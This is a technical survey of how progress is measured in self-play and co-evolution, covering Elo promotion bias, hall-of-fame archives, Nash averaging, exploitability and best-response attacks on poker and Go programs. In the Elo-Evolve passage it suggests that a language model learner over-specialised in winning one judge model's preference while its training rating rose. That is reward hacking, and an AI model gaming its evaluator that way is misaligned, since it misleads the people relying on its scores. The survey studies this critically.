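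In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used this method on simulated block creatures that competed to end up closest to a cube. A full tournament over 500 generations would have taken too long, so they used only about every tenth champion, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100.

In one run, the champion from around generation 110 could beat every sampled champion from the opposing population, earlier or later. Evolution still replaced it with a new creature that got even closer to the cube against the current opponent. The opposing population then found a counter-strategy that beat the new champion but would have lost to the old one. The learning signal had favoured the new champion because the signal measured performance against only one opponent. Only the replayed matches showed that the population had given up a better player.

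Even this table covers only one run, and its later opponents share a history with the earlier ones. Miconi and Channon say that relying on it is like confusing training data with test data. They therefore took the 50 sampled champions from each of four populations (two populations from each of two runs) and tested each champion against the 150 from the other three populations.

The ranking changed. Several champions from one population had beaten every opponent in their own run. Two of them also beat nearly all of the 150, but others with the same perfect record did much worse, including the discarded champion from around generation 110. That champion was still better than its replacement against the opponents in its own run, but weaker than its record there suggested. One population in the second run had some champions with perfect records but performed worse overall than a population from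 the first run that had none.

Tests against opponents from independent runs, called cross-tests, come closest to measuring global progress. But runs that use the same algorithm and the same kind of network may all miss the same strategy, and cross-tests would then never reveal a player's weakness to it.

### Training against a hall of fame

One way to stop learners from forgetting how to beat old opponents is to keep those opponents in training. Rosin and Belew proposed storing each generation's champion in a "hall of fame" and having new players play the stored champions as well as the current one.

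Nolfi and Floreano tested a hall of fame with predator and prey robots. According to Miconi, players trained this way were significantly better at defeating their ancestors' opponents, as expected, since the training rewarded that. But they sometimes lost to players from runs without a hall of fame, which they had not met in training.

Miconi attributes this to the archive changing more and more slowly as it grows. If a learner picks opponents from the archive at random, the newest champion is the opponent in a tenth of the games when the archive holds ten players and a thousandth when it holds a thousand. New strategies then have little influence on training, and the learner is in effect training against a fixed set of opponents. Success against an archive is therefore weak evidence of global progress, particularly if the learner trained on that archive. The losses occurred only in some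 conditions, so the result does not count against archives in general.

### A comparison of four algorithms

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared four algorithms that chose opponents in different ways, again with simulated predators and prey. The robots moved in a walled arena three metres square. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's. The prey could drive slightly faster, which kept the contest balanced. Each algorithm had ten independent runs of 75 billion simulation steps, including the steps it spent testing its own robots.

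Three of the algorithms used archives:

- Archive stored the best robot of every generation and picked training opponents from the store at random.
- Maxsolve* limited the store to 25,000 robots and removed those that another stored robot matched or outperformed against opponents from every period.
- Archive* had ten populations contribute to a shared store, to make the opponents more varied.

The fourth, Generalist, had no archive and maintained 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations it copied ten robots from one side and trained the copies against ten opponents that were especially hard for them. It then tested the copies against all 80 opponents and kept only those that outperformed the worst robots in the current population. Testing against all 80 works like a held-out test within the training loop, because a change that helps only against the ten training opponents is unlikely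 to survive.

Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and held a master tournament between robots from the phase boundaries. If progress has been steady, the final robots should score higher the older their opponents are. The table gives the number of phases, counting back from the end of training, over which this held. It also gives the average scores from a separate test in which the 40 predator champions, one from each run, played the 40 prey champions.

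| Algorithm | Phases of steady progress (predators / prey) | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 4 / 4 | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 4 / 4 | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 3 / 5 | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 10 / 10 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four algorithms made progress overall. Robots usually did better against past opponents than future ones, and later robots usually did better than earlier ones against opponents from further in the future. The three archive methods also had periods of regression, though fewer than periods of progress. Only Generalist improved in every phase. Its champions significantly outperformed those of the other three algorithms, while the difference between Archive and Maxsolve* could easily have been due to chance.

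Archive and Archive* made similarly steady progress against their own past opponents, but Archive* produced significantly better champions. Comparing them by historical progress alone would have missed this difference.

The tournament results are averages over ten runs, which can hide cycles. If one run is rising while another is falling, their average may rise smoothly or hardly change. The experiment also did not include robots trained only against current opponents, so it does not directly retest the 1998 finding. Even Generalist's champions had specific weaknesses. One of its predators was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a certain prey moved back and forth.

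### Go and badminton

Recent self-play projects use simpler versions of these tests. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* describes QZero, a Go program that learned without searching ahead. Its progress curve sums the newest network's win rates against a pool of earlier networks, each measured over the last ten games. The curve was nearly straight, which the researchers interpret as steady improvement with no sign of levelling off.

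A straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum can rise just from the pool growing. If the newest network beats every earlier one 60% of the time, the sum is 60 with 100 networks in the pool and 120 with 200. A learner going round the rock-paper-scissors circle would beat about a third of its past selves, so its sum would also rise in a nearly straight line, by about a third of a point for each network added. Dividing by the number of networks would fix the problem, but the paper does not give the size of the pool.

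Better evidence comes from outside the training run. After five months, QZero played people on an online Go platform that matches players by rank. It settled at 5D, on a scale that runs from 18K up to 1K and then from 1D to 9D. QZero had started from random moves and never trained on human games, so these opponents were independent of its history. This is strong evidence of a great deal of global progress, but a single measurement at the end cannot show whether that progress was steady.

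*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) gives a full table of results instead of a sum. The learner plays single rallies in a badminton simulator. Ding saved a checkpoint every 200,000 steps up to 6 million and tested checkpoints against this pool of 30, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but in some patches of the table they did worse than their extra training would suggest. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so one or two results in a table row of 30 could fall outside it by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for whole patches. Ding describes them as a sign of possible non-transitivity, which seems fair for a table from a single training run.

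A second experiment used five training runs. For the first 3 million steps, the learner mostly played its recent checkpoints. Each run then split into two branches. One continued as before and stopped improving at around 3 million steps. The other drew 70% of its opponents from the learner's longer history, with newer checkpoints more likely than older ones, and most of the rest were recent checkpoints or simple hand-written players. It kept improving until 5 or 6 million steps. Favouring newer checkpoints may have helped it avoid the problem of the ever-growing hall of fame, though Ding did not test this separately. The ratings behind the comparison come from matches among related checkpoints, so they are better evidence of historical progress than of global progress.

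### How cyclic real games are

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case of cycling. If games such as chess and Go had cycles at every level of skill, self-play probably could not have produced such strong players. To explain why it did, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles. It narrows towards the highest skill, because few styles work against excellent play, and towards the lowest, because there are few ways to lose to everyone.

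"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist in many games. Suppose each player can use its early moves to signal which strategy it is following, while both players can still win or lose. Every strategy can then include the same list of who should win each pairing, and the two players can play to produce the listed result. The list can specify any set of winners, including one that forms a cycle. In Tic-Tac-Toe, this gives a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones in different orders on its own half of the board, which gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

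Nobody would play Go like this, and rewarding a learner for winning doesn't encourage it to. The proof shows that enormous cycles exist, but it doesn't show that training will encounter them.

To study more natural play, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a three-by-three board and the video game StarCraft II. For most of these games, they generated about 1,000 players, including some that tried to lose, by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. They found the Nash equilibrium among these players, put every player with nonzero probability in it into the first cluster, removed that cluster and repeated. Each cluster scores at least zero in relative population performance against every later one, so the order of the clusters reflects skill. A cluster's size indicates how many styles it takes to play well at that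 level. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels.

The researchers also simulated training on these sets of players. At each step, they replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest available player that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, almost always reached the best strategy. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population size helped, and in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, a population of one was enough.

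A thousand players is a tiny sample of the available strategies, since even Tic-Tac-Toe has more than $10^{567}$ that behave differently. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may be uneven, and part of the shape could come from how they generated the players. Changing the random seed may produce more variety in a shallow search than in a deep one that nearly always finds the best move, and this alone would make the clusters smaller near the top.

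Chess games between people provide a partial check, because search programs set to a shallow depth play quite differently from human beginners. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used over a billion human games from two online servers. They measured cycling by the size of the clusters and by the number of three-way cycles, and both measures produced the spinning-top shape. Cycling was greatest at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players also are.

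Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold players back at this level, since someone who learns to beat one style may become vulnerable to another. This is plausible, but the overlap could have other explanations. For example, online servers usually give every newcomer the same starting rating, so ratings would bunch in the middle even without cycles. Testing the idea would require following individual players over time to see whether they improve against some styles while getting worse against others.

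The spinning-top account doesn't apply to every game. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters keep growing as skill increases, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which areas receive the most coins. Even in games that fit, the narrow top still contains cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the best strategies for three-by-three Go formed clusters of more than one strategy. Full-sized Go also has a cycle at high skill, in which an attacking program beats superhuman programs but loses to ordinary amateurs.

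## Ratings computed during training

An Elo rating rises a little with each narrow win over an earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't stay flat the way self-play win rates do. Whether the rise reflects progress depends on which games are used to calculate the rating.

### How a chain of matches becomes a rating

If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the Elo formula predicts A's average score, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as one half:

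$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Only the difference matters. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The same formula, rearranged, turns a match score $s$ into a rating difference:

$$R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The least compute-intensive way to rate a training run is to give the first checkpoint a rating of 0, play each new checkpoint against the one before, and add up the rating differences. If the second checkpoint scores 60% against the first, its rating is 70. If the third scores 60% against the second, its rating is 141. The formula then predicts that the third would score 69% against the first, although the two have not played each other.

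That prediction assumes that skill has one dimension, so that rating differences add up. In a non-transitive game, the third checkpoint could lose to the first even as the ratings rise. The matches also have to connect all the players. Comparing ratings between two training runs is meaningless if their players never meet, because adding 500 points to everyone in one run doesn't change the predictions within either run. The pool also needs variety, because results against closely related players are weak evidence of strength against others.

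Errors also build up along the chain. In a 400-game match between equal players, the standard error of the score is 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 rating points. Over 40 such matches, random errors partly cancel and leave a standard error of about 110 points, but errors that always have the same sign add up in full.

### Promotion bias

Many Go and chess programs follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, in which a new network replaces the current champion only after winning a match. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) required a new network to win at least 55% of 400 games. This is a sensible way to keep weaker networks out, but using the same 400 games to compute the rating causes problems.

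A candidate exactly as strong as the champion has a 2.6% chance of winning at least 220 of the 400 games, or 55%. When it does, the rating rises by at least 35 points, the lead that a 55% score implies. When an equal candidate scores 45%, the champion stays and the rating doesn't change, so the chain of ratings includes lucky matches but not unlucky ones.

The table shows the effect for candidates of different strengths, assuming independent games without draws:

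| Candidate's true score against the champion | True gain | Chance of promotion | Average recorded gain if promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.6% | 41 |
| 52% | 14 | 12% | 43 |
| 55% | 35 | 52% | 48 |
| 60% | 70 | 98% | 71 |

The bias is largest for small improvements and almost vanishes for large ones. It therefore grows late in training, when engineers use the curve to decide whether to keep paying for the run. Forty promotions at the minimum of 35 points each add up to a rated gain of 1,400 points, which would mean losing about one game in 3,000 to the original network, but the true gain could be far smaller or even zero.

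Short matches make the inflation of chained ratings worse. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2020) requires a new network, by default, to win more than 60% of 40 games. A network equal to the old one does this about 8% of the time, and its 25 or more wins would add at least 89 points to a chained rating even though it is no stronger.

A simple remedy is to play a second match between the new and old champions after each promotion and compute the rating from only those games. This removes the bias towards lucky results, but it doesn't show whether the new champion is also better against other opponents.

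### The same Go networks on two scales

Pasqualini and colleagues, from the group behind the 9×9 Go program SAI, trained networks to maximise their margin of victory instead of their chance of winning. They first rated the networks from promotion matches alone, starting from 0 for a random network. They called these ratings uncalibrated and noted that such ratings are biased upward.

The best network played four SAI networks from a separate training run to measure the networks' actual strength. It scored 48% against an opponent rated about 3000. Its calibrated rating was roughly 2950, while the network at the 56th promotion had an uncalibrated rating of 4720. The two scales nearly agreed for the fourth promoted network, at 1000 and 1086, so most of the gap of nearly 1,800 points developed later in training.

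The last few promotions look especially doubtful. Between the 52nd and the 56th, the uncalibrated rating rose by 146 points, or about 37 per promotion, barely above the minimum the rule allows. The researchers had enlarged the network before these promotions, at about 900,000 self-play games. They then rated 14 of the networks more carefully, using 207 matches of 20 games against 32 SAI networks, and found no relevant improvement after the enlargement.

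Lucky promotions probably explain only part of the gap. If every candidate had been exactly as strong as the champion, about 18 would have been promoted by luck over the run's roughly 700 rounds of training and testing. Some candidates were surely stronger than the champion, and their gains would have been overstated too. Others may have learned to beat their predecessor in ways that didn't work against SAI. These causes can't be separated without rematches.

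Pasqualini and colleagues used the uncalibrated curve mainly to see when training had stalled, and decided in advance to stop after 40 rounds without a promotion. This is a safer use, but lucky promotions would often keep a stalled run going. If every candidate were exactly as strong as the champion, there would be a 65% chance of at least one promotion in 40 rounds.

The calibrated rating is also uncertain. By the Elo formula, the best network's results against the four SAI opponents imply ratings of about 2730, 2940, 2990 and 3210, with higher estimates from stronger opponents. Sampling error in matches of 200 games is too small to explain that spread, so a single rating doesn't quite describe the network's strength, even against four opponents from the same run.

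### Training ratings and a final tournament

Wang and colleagues compared ratings computed during training with a tournament held afterwards. Their programs learned small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game in which players try to line up stones. Each network predicted the result of the game and the moves a search would prefer. The researchers tried four loss functions, which measured errors in the move predictions, errors in the result predictions, the sum of the two, or their product. They trained eight networks with each function.

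On a five-by-five Connect Four board, both the losses and the Elo rating fell during training. Wang and colleagues interpret the falling rating as the players getting weaker, but also suggest that bias in the training rating may be responsible. The falling losses don't show which explanation is right, because the network learns from its own games and its predictions can improve when those games become more predictable.

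After training, all 32 final networks for each game played a 20-round round-robin tournament, with a random player included. This put every network on one scale, whereas the training ratings came from separate runs, and players from different runs had never played each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that training ratings are typically biased and can differ greatly from tournament ratings, and they recommend the tournament for comparing final players. The tournament doesn't resolve the Connect Four puzzle, because it included no early checkpoints.

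### AlphaStar and the worst result

Even a rating based on games against good outside opponents can hide a weakness, because it condenses many results into one number. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is an example. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing its training opponents. They rated the resulting agents against a separate set of test agents and also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

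| Training opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with the hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play against the current version came within 21 rating points of the best method. Yet at a typical moment in training, some past version could beat the current one more often than not. Training only against past versions avoided this but produced much weaker agents, so being able to beat old opponents doesn't make an agent strong. The comparison used one map, one of the game's three races and a shortened training run, so the numbers may differ in the full game.

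These ratings aren't comparable with those of the Go programs. The formula that Vinyals and colleagues give uses $e$ where the usual one uses 10, so a 400-point lead predicts a score of 73% instead of 91%.

The full system trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 frozen players. Three main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and past members of the league. The system gave each past opponent a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against it and $p$ controls how strongly to favour hard opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero. The other nine agents were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

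In the smaller comparison, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' test Elo from 1,540 to 1,824. During the full run, the ratings of the exploiters that targeted the main agents fell. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as the main agents becoming harder to exploit, though the ratings would also have fallen if the exploiters had become weaker. Better evidence is that the main agents beat a steadily growing share of 17 strategies that the team trained separately and kept out of the league. In anonymous games on the official online server, the final agents rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

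In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained StarCraft II agents on recorded human games and tested them against seven fixed opponents: a built-in bot and six reference agents. One of their standard measures, robustness, is based on an agent's lowest win rate against any of these opponents. The printed formula is one minus this rate, but the reported results fit the rate itself, since the strongest agent scores 100%.

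The top three reference agents had Elo ratings of 1578, 1563 and 1548, and robustness of 50%, 43% and 43%. The top agent's 50% robustness is probably its result against a copy of itself, since the pool includes the reference agents. Against the built-in bot, the three agents' win rates were 95%, 97% and 98%, which would rank them in the opposite order. The differences are small, but they show that win rates against a single easy opponent can be a poor way to distinguish good agents.

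An agent's lowest measured win rate against a pool of opponents tends to exaggerate its weakness because of noise, just as promotion exaggerates strength. If its true win rate is 50% against each of 20 opponents and it plays 100 games against each, its lowest measured win rate will be about 41% on average. Replaying the chosen match again corrects for this. But more games can't reveal a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploits. Finding one requires training an opponent to look for it.

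### Fixed outside opponents

Measuring a network against fixed opponents from outside the training run keeps the rating scale from shifting during training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) used this approach for a chess network that learned from self-play in 2.5 days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The opponent was Stockfish 13, an older version of a leading chess engine, limited to a fixed number of positions per move so that a faster computer wouldn't make it stronger. Each final match consisted of 100 games, two from each of 50 openings, with the players swapping colours between the two.

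At 100,000 searches per move, Braun's network won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19 against Stockfish at 200,000 positions. This score of 53% implies a rating 21 points above Stockfish's. A published calibration rates Stockfish at 3230 at that setting, so the network's rating is 3251. The 95% interval, from 3206 to 3297, accounts for luck in the games but not for errors in the calibration.

Braun checked each rating against a second Stockfish setting. The two estimates differed by 4 points at 100,000 searches and by 128 at 100 searches. The rating depends on the search budget as well as the network. The same network rated only 1658 when it chose moves without searching, so a curve that mixed search budgets could rise by well over a thousand points without any learning.

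The project also shows why promotion and measurement should use separate games. An early version promoted networks based on training loss, and it promoted one that was about 270 points weaker than the champion. Braun then required networks to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches. A network only as strong as the champion can pass easily, but passing doesn't raise the progress curve, because the curve comes from games against Stockfish.

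Late in training, that curve was almost flat. Across 28 evaluations over 9.2 hours, the average rating was only 3 points higher in the second half than in the first. Ratings computed from a chain of promotion matches could have kept rising over the same period. Braun picked the final network from near the top of the curve, which favours networks with lucky scores, but then measured its strength in separate matches.

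Fixed opponents can become too weak to rate an agent precisely. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, the final AlphaStar agent from 2019 beat every reference opponent in essentially all games. Its rating was 2,968, which is 1,390 points above the best reference agent and corresponds to one loss in about 3,000 games. A rating this high depends on a handful of losses, and an agent that never lost would have an infinite rating. *AlphaStar Unplugged* recommends adding stronger opponents when this happens.

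### Nash averaging

A mixed pool raises the question of how much each opponent should count. Checkpoints saved close together are near-copies, so a run that saves more of them has more influence on everyone's average. Suppose a pool contains three copies of rock, one paper and one scissors. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, the scores are:

| Player | Average over the pool | Nash average |
|---|---|---|
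| Rock (each copy) | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | 0 |

Paper comes first only because the pool is full of rocks. Elo ratings fitted to the same results would give the same order.

Nash averaging weights the opponents by a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each side picks a player from the pool. If the pool consists of rock, paper and scissors players, with several copies of rock, the equilibrium gives one third of the weight to each move. The copies of rock share their third, so adding a hundred more would not change any player's rating.

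*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Nash averaging because Elo is sensitive to the choice of policies in the pool. The agents played three-a-side volleyball with simulated drones. After the last stage of training, the learner beat its version from the previous stage in 71.5% of games. To check that the learner hadn't only gained an advantage over that one opponent, the researchers also computed a Nash average over ten policies drawn at random from all their training runs, including those of rival methods.

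Nash averaging removes the effect of duplicate opponents on ratings, but not the effect of missing ones. It can also discard useful information. If one player beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that player, and the others are scored only on their results against it. Two players who lose every game to it receive the same score, even if one always beats the other.

### Ratings that choose the opponents

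Some projects feed the rating back into training. In Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, a language model competes against three other models, and a judge model decides whose answer is better. Each win is a reward and also raises the learner's Elo rating. The system then picks opponents with ratings close to the learner's, with probability

$$p(M_k) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|R - R_k|}{T}\right)$$

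where $R$ is the learner's rating, $R_k$ is the opponent's, and the temperature $T$ controls how strict the matching is. The learner starts at 1350 and two of its opponents at 1400 and 1700. At $T=20$ it is over three million times as likely to meet the closer one, at $T=200$ about 4.5 times, and at $T=2000$ about 1.2 times.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three settings on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark of how well models follow instructions:

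| Temperature | Final training Elo | AlpacaEval win rate at step 700 | At step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 2400 | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| 200 | about 2300 | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| 2000 | about 2000 | 49.9% | 49.7% |

The setting with the highest training rating had the worst benchmark result at step 900. By then, its learner was playing only one opponent, Qwen3-8B. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to that opponent getting worse, but they had generated all the opponents' answers before training, so those answers could not change. It seems more likely that the learner became too specialised in getting one judge to prefer its answers to one fixed set. Its rating could keep rising because it came from the same comparisons as the reward.

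## Exploitability and strong players with hidden weaknesses

Exploitability measures a policy against its single most damaging opponent instead of a pool. Let $v(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average payoff to policy $\pi$ against policy $\sigma$, and $v^*$ the payoff that an equilibrium player can guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define a policy's shortfall as

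$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

In a symmetric zero-sum game, $v^*$ is zero, so the exploitability is the amount a best response wins. In games such as poker, where the two seats differ, researchers average the shortfall over both seats.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the player wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. An opponent who always plays paper reverses those results, so the player loses an average of 0.25 per game. No other opponent does better against this player, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

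| Player | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

If these three players played a tournament, each pair would tie on average, so all three would have the same Elo rating. Exploitability distinguishes between them, and its scale doesn't depend on which players are in the pool.

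Exploitability is hard to compute because an exact best response has to account for every situation that can arise in the game. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game with a six-card deck. It is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and the no-limit version has more than $10^{160}$.

Calculating exploitability exactly has become practical for more games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Researchers had developed several families of specialised algorithms because they believed plain self-play failed in games with hidden information. None outperformed generic policy gradient methods.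 But in the largest games, matches are still the usual test. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exact exploitability for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc poker and head-to-head play for larger ones. *BluffJAX* (2026) uses exploitability for two toy poker games and a fixed, pre-trained opponent for Texas hold'em.

### Why poker researchers stopped trusting match results

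In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind and a small blind of half that size. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear over the later rounds. In every round, a player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise by almost any amount. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Someone who always folds loses an average of 750 mbb per hand, because they forfeit the big blind (1,000 mbb) and the small blind (500 mbb) on alternate hands. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb per hand sizable.

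Luck is one problem with match results. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepStack* that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players whose skill differs considerably. Longer matches reduce the effect of luck, but they can't break ties like those in the rock-paper-scissors table. Similarly, *DeepStack* also reports no discernible relationship between exploitability and head-to-head results in limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability.

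Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc poker agent for 100,000 episodes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-perfect equilibrium player. A best response would have won about 2.39 chips per game from the agent, and about 2.37 from a player that chose its actions at random. The equilibrium player won only 30% of what a best response would have won from the agent because it doesn't adapt to its opponent's mistakes. A badly flawed player can therefore look only moderately weak against strong opponents of this kind.

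### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap way to look for weaknesses in no-limit programs, called local best response. The searcher plays ordinary hands against the program. It can't see the program's private cards, but it can ask how likely the program would be to take each action with any given pair. It then proceeds as follows:

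1. List the pairs of private cards that the program could hold, and give them equal probabilities.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply each pair's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with it. Rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Calculate the chance $w$ of winning if both players stay in until the end, by dealing out every possible set of remaining shared cards.
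4. Value a call at $wP - (1-w)c$, where $P$ is the pot and $c$ is the cost of calling.
5. For each possible bet $b$, find the probability $f$ that the program folds and the chance $w'$ of beating the hands it would keep. Value the bet at $fP + (1-f)\,[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)]$.
6. Choose the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is above zero.

Step 2 applies Bayes' rule. If a program always bets with strong hands and bets with weak ones a fifth of the time, a bet raises the odds of a strong hand from 1:1 to 5:1. For steps 4 to 6, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the searcher has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If the program would fold 60% of the time to a bet of 10, and the searcher beats 25% of the hands that remain, the bet gains 6 on average from folds and loses 1 from calls. Betting is therefore worth 5, so the searcher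 bets.

The method looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets after that. Both simplifications can reduce the searcher's winnings. Because the searcher plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older programs from the University of Alberta, both called Hyperborean, and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1. The table shows the searcher's winnings in mbb. In the rows marked "late", the searcher only checked or called during the first two betting rounds.

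| Actions the searcher considered | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also a pot-sized bet and all-in, late | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, late | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Each program lost at least 3,300 mbb in its worst setting, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Most of the loss came from grouping similar hands and playing every hand in a group the same way, a shortcut that made the game small enough to solve. Rival programs used the same shortcut and didn't search for the weaknesses it caused, so the competition didn't reveal them.

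Slumbot and Act1 finished within 20 mbb of each other in direct play, yet Moravčík and colleagues describe Act1 as 1,300 mbb less exploitable. Because that figure compares two lower bounds, the true gap could be larger or smaller, and Slumbot could even be the less exploitable program. The gap between the bounds also depends on the setting. It is 1,423 mbb in the second row of the table and 461 mbb in the last. It is much safer to conclude that both programs had weaknesses over 150 times as large as the margin between them in direct play.

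The table also shows how much the result depends on the searcher. The searcher won 619 mbb from the older Hyperborean when it considered 56 bet sizes from the start, and 5,062 mbb when it waited two rounds to do so. A true best response would never do worse with more options. This searcher did because it bet before it had much information about the opponent's cards and before the pot had grown.

A search that finds no way to exploit a player is weak evidence that the player is safe. Lisý and Bowling tested a player that always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. With 200 big blinds at stake, the best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then goes all-in with the better half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets. This strategy earns 50 big blinds per hand, but a search limited to folding and calling won nothing.

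Another test used a program that distinguished every hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. The searcher lost 536 mbb when it kept to those sizes, although a full best response with the same options would have won 90 mbb. With other bet sizes, the searcher won 2,403 mbb.

### DeepStack's evaluation

Moravčík and colleagues' program DeepStack computes a new strategy for the actual situation at each decision, without grouping hands. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions further ahead.

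DeepStack first played 33 professionals, who completed a total of 44,852 hands. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A statistical correction for luck changed the estimate to 486, with a margin of error of 40. Of the 11 professionals who finished all 3,000 of their hands, 10 lost by a statistically significant margin.

Moravčík and colleagues also ran local best response against DeepStack in four settings. The searcher lost in all of them, by 383 to 775 mbb. DeepStack clearly lacked the flaws that the search had found in earlier programs, but the test established no lower bound on its exploitability above zero, which holds for any player. They conclude that DeepStack is either much less exploitable than those programs or requires a more sophisticated search to exploit.

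Theory doesn't settle the question either. The method provably approaches equilibrium play as its value estimates improve and its computing time grows, but the proof doesn't cover the version that played the professionals, which considered only a few bet sizes so that it could act at human speed.

### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on rules of thumb specific to poker, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with learning. Once the target player is fixed, it is effectively part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes a single-player learning problem. Their attacker combines a neural network with tree search, much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. During its search, it uses the target's policy to predict the target's moves and, in poker, to infer which cards the target may hold.

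They first checked the method on games where the exact answer is available:

| Game and target | Share of the exact value that the learned attacker found |
|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random player | 86% |
| Leduc poker, trained agent | 93% |
| Liar's Dice, random player | 94% |
| Liar's Dice, trained agent | 97% |

In a larger form of hold'em, the learned attacker found 99% of the exact value against a random player, while local best response found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and local best response found 99%, because local best response assumes that behaviour. Each method can miss weaknesses that the other finds, so an evaluator who can run both should do so and report the higher figure.

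Timbers and colleagues then attacked versions of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. In chess, the attacker beat a target that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not targets that had trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect that the attacker never won a game against these later targets and so had no learning signal, like the losing side in disengaged coevolution. The attacker may therefore have failed more because of its own training than because the targets were strong.

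In Go, the attacker learned to beat AlphaZero at every search budget tested, though learning took longer when AlphaZero searched more. But the attacker won by steering the game towards a final position that AlphaZero had misjudged under computer scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero.

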